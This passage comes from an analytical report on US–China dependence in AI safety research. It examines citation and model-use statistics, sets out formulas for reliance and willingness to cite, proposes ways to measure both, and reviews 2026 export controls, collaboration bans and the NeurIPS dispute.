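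That calculation also suggests that the counts may be incomplete. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 5,290 posters, the same total that WIRED used. A 41% share would be about 2,170 Chinese papers, so the 106 papers with Llama would be only 5% of them. In Dunivin's data, about 30% of all papers that used language models in the first half of 2026 used Llama, even after its popularity had fallen. If the rate was similar among Chinese papers at NeurIPS, only about 350 of the 2,170 used any language model, which seems low for a machine learning conference in 2025.

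More likely, WIRED counted only papers in which the model was prominent. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), a news item about the analysis, calls Llama "a key element" of the Chinese papers but Qwen only "a part of" the American ones. The journalist may have varied the wording to avoid repetition. If the wording reflects two different thresholds, the American count used the looser one and the real gap is wider than 1.7.

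The comparison covers only one model family from each country, so it leaves out Chinese papers that used GPT and American papers that used DeepSeek. This is a bigger limitation than the conference's 141 joint papers, since at these rates only five to seven of them would appear in each count.

WIRED also found the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, in 292 papers with Chinese authors. This is weak evidence of current dependence. Llama and Qwen are both Transformers, so a team in Hangzhou that uses only Chinese models still uses the design. Nobody has to download it from Google, and Google can't withdraw it. Trišović and colleagues left the original Transformer out of their list for much the same reason: it was an architecture that its makers had not released as a trained model.

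Counts of actual models can also be out of date. The average model that computer scientists used or customized between 2019 and 2024 was 4.7 years old. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese developers' reliance on American-trained models as a short phase, and says the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it was ending by releasing R1 a little over two years after ChatGPT. Papers may go on using Llama for years after companies have switched to other models.

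The problem of assigning a country also recurs with old models. The most widely adopted model in computer science was ResNet, an image model from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so its use could count as dependence on either country.

### Model use by country

Dunivin provides the most complete figures by affiliation, again for all fields of research. They cover only papers that used a single model family, because choosing one model is better evidence of what a researcher relies on than testing a dozen. A paper counts as Chinese if its first or last author has an affiliation in China. The table shows estimates for mid-2026, adjusted for differences in research field. The last column is 100% minus the two published percentages.

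| Papers | Chinese open models | Other open models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese affiliation | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers in China are four times as likely as researchers with no link to China to choose a Chinese open model, and slightly less likely to choose a non-Chinese open model. Dunivin concludes that they prefer Chinese models rather than open models in general.

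The last column is more relevant to dependence than the comparison of open models. Across all single-family papers in 2026, nearly all proprietary use was of GPT, Gemini and Claude. If the same is true of the Chinese papers, close to half of them relied on a closed American model. Adding the other open models, most of which are also American, brings the share to around 60%. Of the papers with no link to China, 9% relied on a Chinese open model. Comparing only open models, such as Llama and Qwen, leaves out most of this difference.

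The second row covers the whole world outside China, not just the United States, and excludes papers whose first or last author has a Chinese name. The excluded papers used Chinese open models 15.4% of the time. Many such authors presumably work in the United States, so the American figure could well be above 9.2%.

Missing affiliations distort the first row. Among 2026 papers whose first or last author has a Chinese name, Dunivin could find a country for 72% of those that used a proprietary model but 56% of those that used an open one. If papers from institutions in China have the same gap, the first row underrepresents open models, and correcting for this would raise the models' combined share from 52% to about 58%. Papers from China would still rely on foreign models far more often than the other papers rely on Chinese ones.

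### Safety models and datasets

Nobody seems to have published a count like this for AI safety papers. These papers may differ from others because they often test many models at once, which makes availability matter more than preference. Dunivin found that 65% of the 2026 papers that used several model families included GPT, 62% included Qwen and 41% included Llama, but did not break these figures down by country.

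*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), for example, uses open models from both countries. Of the 23 models it examines, 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and nine come from Meta or OpenAI. Six of the 23 are safeguard models, which developers train specifically to catch harmful content. Three of these come from Alibaba, one from Meta and two from OpenAI. The study compares models' internal representations at different stages of training, which requires access to their weights and so rules out models like Claude, whose weights are not public. A citation count might include one reference to Qwen3 and one to Llama 3, although the paper uses 14 versions of Qwen3 and three of Llama 3.

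American institutions have supplied more of the open safety data than Chinese ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open datasets, published up to December 2024, for testing or improving the safety of language models. The five universities and nonprofits with the most datasets are all American, led by Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI with 15 each. Among the top five companies, Meta has 13, Anthropic nine, and Alibaba, the only Chinese company, four.

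Röttger and colleagues' search method may exaggerate this lead. They started with datasets they knew, asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, both blocked in mainland China, and then followed references. Still, 113 of the datasets are only in English and ten only in Chinese. A Chinese team that wants an international audience can use the English datasets directly, while few American teams have any use for the Chinese ones.

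In 2022 Anthropic released conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Developers can train a model on these conversations or use only the questions as a test. All the questions in QHarm, a later safety test, come from this release. Researchers who run QHarm can cite it without citing Anthropic. The Microsoft Research Asia preprint that tried to improve on Constitutional AI started instead from Anthropic's published method, which a team can apply to any model and any data.

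On the Chinese side, AgentDoG came with ATBench, a benchmark of 500 recorded agent interactions checked by people. An American team could cite it as related work, test its own monitor on it, or train a monitor on the recordings, although they would then no longer be a fair test of that monitor. The team could also fine-tune AgentDoG. If it chose the Llama version, it would be building on a Chinese model that was built on an American one, but a count of artifacts by country would include only the Chinese model.

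Some Chinese benchmarks are easier for foreigners to adopt than others. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, whose questions about cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm would suit developers in any country. The same lab's FLAMES also tests for Chinese values such as harmony. If few American papers use FLAMES, that reflects its purpose more than its quality.

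These cases are only illustrations, and citation counts are a doubtful way to generalize from them. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used citations as a proxy for the adoption of 31 safety benchmarks and spent over 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code. Only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code had significantly more citations, which suggests that some of those citations reflect real use. But benchmarks by prominent authors also had more citations, although their code was no better, so those extra citations seem to reflect attention more than use.

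Chu and colleagues point out that each team has to repair broken code in its own way, so results that two papers report on the same benchmark may come from different tests.

### What reference lists miss

Researchers often use software without citing it. Some of the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's Python library, and an update to that library broke code that didn't specify a version. These benchmarks depend on an American company's software whether or not their papers cite it. Much of the standard software for machine learning is American, so citation counts probably understate Chinese reliance on American work more than American reliance on Chinese work. Searching the code would find such tools, but only 44% of the 382 ordinary safety papers in the same study had a public repository.

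References can also go missing when datasets are recycled. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. A paper that uses a recycled dataset may cite only the latest version. Since American institutions published most heavily in the early years, most of the missing references are probably to American work.

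Safety results that Americans publish only in blog or forum posts are usually missing from citation counts as well as paper counts, so a Chinese paper's citation of such a post usually isn't counted as a reference to American work. Trišović and colleagues note that developers introduced some models in blog posts or code repositories instead of papers, and databases of papers can't count citations to those models. Chinese researchers also post work outside the databases, for example on WeChat, but American authors are less likely to read it and cite it. This omission too probably hides more Chinese use of American work than American use of Chinese work.

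Papers in Chinese are missing because the data behind *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* covers mainly English-language publications. The data therefore undercounts Chinese use of both US models, such as Llama and GPT, and Chinese models, such as Qwen. The effect on the balance between the two is unclear.

American companies probably make more use of Chinese work than their publications show. The Deep View reports that many developers in Silicon Valley are building on Chinese open models because they are cheap. A start-up that does so has no reason to write a paper about it. American AI companies also employ large safety teams, and if one of them adopts an idea from a Chinese paper, outsiders may never find out. Chinese companies surely do the same with American research, but American open models have lost ground, so unpublished use of the other country's models, at least, is probably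 more common in American companies.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts new derivatives on model-sharing sites, meaning models fine-tuned or adapted from an open one. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of them in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. These counts are direct evidence of building on a model, and few of the derivatives will ever appear in a reference list. But the report classifies each derivative by the origin of its base model, so a version of Qwen fine-tuned by an American hobbyist counts the same as one fine-tuned by an Alibaba engineer. Measuring American dependence on Chinese models would require knowing where the developers of the derivatives work, and many accounts on these sites don't include that information.

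## Measuring whether dependence is one-sided or mutual

Researchers may use American papers and models more than Chinese ones partly because they have had more American ones to choose from. To separate that effect from researchers' habits, a measure of balance needs two figures for each country: reliance, the share of its references that go to the other country, and willingness, how readily its researchers cite a paper from the other country compared with a domestic one.

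Let r(A→C) be the number of references from American papers to Chinese ones, and N(A) and N(C) the numbers of American and Chinese papers available to cite. For American authors:

reliance = r(A→C) ÷ [r(A→A) + r(A→C)]

willingness = [r(A→C) ÷ r(A→A)] ÷ [N(C) ÷ N(A)]

Swapping A and C gives the Chinese figures, and the difference between the two reliance figures shows how one-sided the dependence is. A willingness of 1 means authors cite a foreign paper as readily as a domestic one. In the hypothetical field of 600 American and 400 Chinese papers, American willingness is (200/800) ÷ (400/600), or 0.375, and Chinese willingness is 0.67. "Willingness" is a loose term, because authors who have never heard of a paper, or who work on something else, lower the figure as much as authors who deliberately avoid citing it.

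Both formulas leave out third countries. This doesn't affect willingness, but it makes reliance higher than the other country's share of the whole reference list. In the NeurIPS data, 34% of all Chinese references went to American papers, but the figure rises to 62% when only references to American and Chinese papers are counted.

### The same habits with different numbers of papers

Suppose the field has 60 American and 34 Chinese papers. Americans cite a Chinese paper 0.4 times as readily as an American one, and Chinese authors cite an American paper 0.9 times as readily as a Chinese one. For an American author, the 34 Chinese papers then count as 34 × 0.4 = 13.6 American ones, so they receive 13.6 / (60 + 13.6) = 18.5% of the references. For a Chinese author, the 60 American papers count as 60 × 0.9 = 54 Chinese ones, so they receive 54 / (34 + 54) = 61.4%.

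| Papers available to cite | American reliance on China | Chinese reliance on the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 American, 34 Chinese | 18.5% | 61.4% | 43 points |
| 47 American, 47 Chinese | 28.6% | 47.4% | 19 points |
| 34 American, 60 Chinese | 41.4% | 33.8% | 8 points the other way |

The willingness of each country's authors to cite foreign work stays the same across the rows. In the last row, American papers rely more on Chinese work than Chinese papers do on American work, even though American authors are still less willing to cite abroad.

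The example's figures are close to real ones. Taken at face value, the NeurIPS data give a willingness of 0.39 for American authors and 0.92 for Chinese authors. ETO counts 1.75 American safety articles for every Chinese one, almost the same ratio as 60 to 34.

ETO's growth figures show how misleading a trend in raw shares could be. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles grew steadily from 1,500 to 2,500 for the US and from 460 to 2,100 for China. If authors had cited only articles from the current year, and the citation ratios had stayed at 0.4 for American authors and 0.9 for Chinese authors, American reliance on Chinese work would have risen from 11% to 25%, while Chinese reliance on American work would have fallen from 75% to 52%. The gap would have shrunk from 64 points to 27. Reliance would have become much more mutual, but it would be wrong to conclude that Americans had started taking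 Chinese work more seriously.

### Separation is easier to measure than balance

Multiplying the two willingness figures makes the numbers of papers cancel out:

American willingness × Chinese willingness = [r(A→C) × r(C→A)] ÷ [r(A→A) × r(C→C)]

This product measures how separate the two communities are, whichever side is responsible. An analyst can calculate it without knowing how many papers were available to cite. A value of 1 means no separation. For NeurIPS it is about 0.36, the reciprocal of the 2.8 calculated earlier from the same data.

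The ratio of the two sides' willingness to cite each other shows which side is less open. But it depends on the square of the ratio of American to Chinese papers, so an error in that second ratio counts twice. At NeurIPS, American authors are less willing if about 64% of the papers available to cite were American, as in the dataset, but the two sides are equally willing if the share was 73%. Since nobody knows this share to within ten percentage points, the data can't show which side is less willing.

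Differences in quality cause the same problem. If American safety articles were 35% more attractive to every reader, as ETO's citation averages suggest at face value, adjusting for appeal would change the worked example's 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.54 and 0.66. This would remove most of the imbalance but leave the product at 0.36. The correction is probably too large, because American articles are older on average and have a bigger home audience. Citations from third countries would be a fairer measure of appeal.

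### Three hypotheses

The evidence so far is compatible with at least three accounts of where the two countries are heading, which make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Product of the two willingness figures | Less willing side | Use of models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing mutual use | Rises toward 1 | Neither, by much | Grows in both directions |
| Continued one-sided reliance | Could be steady | The American side, year after year | Mostly Chinese use of American work |
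| Separation | Falls, or stays well below 1 | Could be either | Each side turns to its own |

Growing mutual use and separation can't both be true of the same kind of work. One-sided reliance can coexist with separation, since Chinese authors could cite American papers less than they used to and still cite them far more than Americans cite Chinese papers. The table omits raw reliance because it doesn't distinguish the hypotheses well. As long as Chinese output grows faster than American output, reliance will tend to even out under all of them.

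The best evidence for separation comes from citations in AI as a whole. The citation shortfall between the two countries grew from 2000 to 2021 in the OpenAlex data, and the low product at NeurIPS also suggests separation. But both sets of AI papers end in 2021, and the evidence for later years is mostly about joint work. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. However, the share of joint papers at NeurIPS barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and in science as a whole, Chinese authors' preference for Chinese work has been falling for about fifteen years.

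Direct citation counts may also overstate the separation. If a team in Toronto improves an American method and a team in Shanghai cites only the Toronto paper, the American idea has reached China without a citation to the American work. Gallo and colleagues found six countries (France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel) whose AI research was drawing closer to both the United States and China. But India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were moving toward China and away from the United States, so some of these indirect routes may be closing.

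"One-sided" describes the level of dependence well. Chinese papers at NeurIPS devoted a much larger share of their references to American work than American papers devoted to Chinese work, and close to half of the Chinese papers that used a single family of language models probably chose a closed American one. Zhao and colleagues give an older example involving data. Duke University withdrew a set of videos for tracking people across cameras because its researchers had filmed students without obtaining their consent. Researchers in China kept using the videos, apparently without taking part in the American debate about whether anyone should, which suggests that reliance doesn't require much contact.

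The prediction that reliance will stay one-sided is weaker. It requires American authors to remain less willing to cite Chinese work than Chinese authors are to cite American work, and the NeurIPS data are too sensitive to the choice of baseline to show that they ever were. The city-level study of all science provides better evidence, since it found that only the Chinese side had a clear preference for the other's work.

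The evidence for growing mutual use is stronger for models than for papers. American authors used Qwen in dozens of NeurIPS papers, and Chinese models have become the usual starting point for new derivatives. No study shows American authors becoming more willing to cite Chinese papers in general. American safety research could use Chinese models more without changing a table of citations between safety papers, because a safety paper that runs its experiments on Qwen typically cites Alibaba's technical report, which isn't a safety paper.

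### Whether AI-wide results apply to safety

Safety papers mostly appear at the same conferences as other machine learning papers, under the same reviewers, and many of the researchers worked on other topics first. Most of the key Chinese groups in Concordia AI's 2024 report had leaders already well known in their fields. Such researchers probably brought their existing contacts and reading habits to safety research. If American researchers overlooked Chinese work on computer vision because they didn't know the people, they are unlikely to become well informed about Chinese work on jailbreaks.

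Safety research has a different mix of topics from AI as a whole, and some of them interest mainly one country. Tests for compliance with Chinese content rules have few American users, and American work on fairness often concerns American law and categories. But attacks on language models work in much the same way wherever the model comes from, so a citation table limited to frontier safety could show less separation between the two countries than one covering all of AI.

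The literature is also young. Papers on the safety of large language models were rare before 2023, and the main citation studies stop before then. A new field tends to have a few widely cited founding papers, and many of those in this field are American, including the Constitutional AI paper. That should raise Chinese reliance on the United States above its level in older fields. The effect might not last, because founding papers receive a smaller share of references once hundreds of newer papers exist.

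Much important American safety work appears only in blog posts, forum essays and system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), which the databases mostly miss. As a result, they miss some Chinese reliance on American work. They also miss the citations that American authors make in these documents, which are mostly to other American work, so American authors look more willing to cite foreign work than they are.

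The finding of separation seems more likely to carry over to AI safety than any finding about which side is less willing to cite the other. The product doesn't depend on how many papers each country wrote or on their general appeal, two of the things most likely to differ between safety and the rest of AI. This is still a guess about citation habits, and someone could check it with existing data.

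### How to test it directly

An analyst would first choose which papers to study, ideally using both ETO's broad collection and Silva's narrow one, and would fix that choice before seeing any results. Papers from 2019 to 2025 would cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release.

The next step is to assign countries by affiliation, after deciding how to handle ambiguous cases. Hong Kong could be counted with China in one version of the analysis and separately in another. Laboratories of multinational companies could have their own category, because excluding them, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes a large part of the field.

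Matching references takes the most work. A safety paper often exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a revised preprint, and the database may hold each as a separate record. The analyst has to merge these records, or citations will go to copies without affiliations. The analyst should also report the share of unmatched references separately for each country, because losing 10% of American references and 30% of Chinese ones would create a false difference between the countries. To include blog posts and company reports, the analyst would have to search the original text of the reference lists for mentions of the main safety forums and company websites.

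Joint American–Chinese papers get their own row and column in the table, as do papers from third countries, which provide a baseline. ETO lists enough German and British safety articles to calculate how readily Americans cite them. If Americans cite German papers 0.4 times as readily as their own, the same figure for Chinese papers is ordinary neglect of foreign work and needs no explanation specific to China. The analyst should also remove self-citations, so that when a researcher moves from Berkeley to Beijing, citations to their own earlier work aren't counted as a transfer of knowledge.

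#### Citation delay

An analyst who calculates willingness separately for each year has to allow for the age of the cited papers. Suppose that in 2024 authors in both countries cite articles from 2021, with no preference for either country. Assuming steady growth, there were about 1,850 American and 850 Chinese safety articles in 2021, so Chinese articles get 850 references for every 1,850 to American ones. An analyst who compares that with the 2,100 Chinese and 2,500 American articles of 2024 will find an American willingness of 0.55 and a Chinese willingness of 1.8. The delay alone makes reliance look strongly one-sided. The analyst can correct for this by comparing each reference only with papers from the same year as the cited one, then averaging over the years.

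Citation delays also limit how recent a measurement of dependence can be. A Chinese paper from late 2025 has had little time to reach American authors, and the papers that cite it may still be under review. Counting only references to papers one to three years old would treat each year alike but would ignore the newest work.

#### Sample size

The narrow collection may be too small to show trends. Suppose one year has 150 purely American and 100 purely Chinese papers, and each cites five earlier safety papers from the two countries. If they cite at the same rates as in the worked example, 139 of the 750 American references go to Chinese papers. The 95% range for American willingness then runs from about 0.33 to 0.48. That range is narrow enough to distinguish American willingness from the Chinese figure of 0.9, but too wide to detect a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 the next year. Detecting that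 rise would take about eight times as many references.

The true range is wider still, because references in the same paper are often related. A paper on a Chinese benchmark, for example, may cite five Chinese papers. Analysts usually account for this with the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random set of whole papers, allowing repeats, recalculates the result each time, and takes the spread of the results as the margin of error. ETO's broad collection has enough papers for yearly figures, but more than a quarter of them aren't really about safety. An analyst has to choose between a narrower definition of safety research that supports only a figure for the whole period and a broader, noisier one that can show a trend.

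#### Checking for real use

Finally, people would read a sample of the references in context and mark the ones where the citing paper actually uses the cited work. The sample needs to include American and Chinese papers' references to both their own country's work and the other country's, so that the foreign references can be compared with the domestic ones.

The results can then correct the willingness figures. If 30% of American references to Chinese papers involve real use, but 20% of American references to American papers do, American willingness to use Chinese work rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 30/20 = 0.6. Reading 100 references of each kind wouldn't be enough, since the corrected figure could be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. With 500 of each kind, or 2,000 in total, the factor falls to about 1.25. At five minutes per reference, this would take 167 hours, perhaps a month for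 one person, although a second reader should check at least part of the sample.

### Policy changes in 2026

Several decisions made or proposed in 2026 could change how knowledge flows between the US and China. Most apply to AI generally or to all of science, and few restrict reading or citing. They affect who can work together, where people publish and which models they can download, so any effect on citations would mostly be delayed and indirect.

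#### China's export controls

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies as part of a revised catalogue. The catalogue would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), DIGITIMES interprets the AI controls as aimed at the most capable systems.

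The exemptions are the part of Beijing's proposed AI export controls that matters most for research. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day Beijing proposed the controls.

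An American team could therefore keep using the Qwen models it has already downloaded and citing the papers it has already read, but its access to future releases is uncertain. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so. Concordia AI headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight".

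Citation counts would be slow to show any effect of the controls, because researchers often use models that are several years old. The effect would appear sooner in how many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights and how many months after launch those weights are released. It would appear next in the methods sections of papers. If American safety papers in 2028 still use Chinese models from 2026 but use newer American ones, new Chinese weights have probably stopped being available. If the papers have replaced both the Chinese and the American models with something else, the controls may not be the reason.

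#### American limits on collaboration

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American computer science, announced in a July 8 letter that researchers it funds may not collaborate with organizations on the government's restricted lists. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agency plans to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The ban replaces case-by-case approval and also covers the organizations' employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

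China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's own research security list now includes some of China's most prominent universities. In October the Pentagon announced the results of audits at major American universities, which had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

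Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has kept scientists from spending NASA money on bilateral work with China. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend that limit to all federal research funding, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). A stopgap funding bill delayed the rule from October to December. The rule would also give political appointees control over grants, according to Song's *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026).

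If these measures work as intended, the number of joint papers should fall first. The NSF ban allows a fairly clean comparison because papers usually name their funders. An analyst could count NSF-funded authors' joint papers with listed Chinese institutions and compare the trend with that for American authors without federal money. A fall only among NSF-funded authors would point to the ban. If both groups' counts fell, researchers without federal money could have become cautious too, or collaboration could have been declining anyway.

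If American researchers hear about Chinese work mainly through people they know, citations could fall a few years after joint papers do. Researchers could test this by checking whether American willingness to cite the listed universities drops, relative to other Chinese universities, after joint papers begin to fall. If joint papers fall but citations don't, personal ties matter less in AI than they seem to in chemistry.

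#### The NeurIPS boycott

NeurIPS's short-lived ban on institutions under American sanctions had consequences after the conference withdrew it. NeurIPS said it had published the wider restriction by mistake and had meant only the Treasury's SDN list of sanctioned people and groups, as Baptista reported at the time. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count papers from the 2026 conference as "representative achievements" in applications for projects it funds. This is narrower than refusing to recognize the papers at all, since the association said it still accepts the influence of papers that Chinese societies have fairly evaluated.

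A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit to NeurIPS for fear of harming their careers. The conference runs from December 6 to 13 (NeurIPS, 2026), and its papers will be the first evidence of how many stayed away.

A drop in Chinese papers at NeurIPS wouldn't by itself mean a drop in citations between the US and China, because the authors may have published elsewhere. An analyst could follow everyone who had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 and see where they publish next. A move to other international conferences would change little, but if they move to Chinese conferences, which the association has been trying to make more competitive, fewer Americans may see the work and citation databases may miss some of the references.

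The number of joint papers at NeurIPS would be harder to interpret. There were 141 in 2025, and if the total number of papers stayed the same, the count would have to fall to about 109 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Joint papers on safety would be too few to show much. If 400 papers were about safety and 2.7% of them were joint, there would be 11, and a fall to 6 could easily be due to chance.

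#### Access to models

Washington also ordered federal civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry condemned the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order probably affects few safety papers directly, since most come from universities and companies, but it could discourage contractors, or university groups that hope for government funding, from building on Qwen or DeepSeek. Comparing model use in papers by government laboratories and by universities would show whether the effect spread beyond government.

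American companies have also made changes to limit distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer of open models on its export blacklist over distillation, but that Anthropic had stopped users from editing parts of a conversation with Claude. Some safety tests rewrite what a model has supposedly already said, so the change could make Claude harder to study for researchers in any country. If Chinese safety researchers replace Claude with open models in those tests, they will use closed American models less, for a reason that has little to do with their opinion of American research.

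In September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. If the talks lead to shared safety tests, these should appear in the methods sections of papers from both countries, probably before they affect citations.
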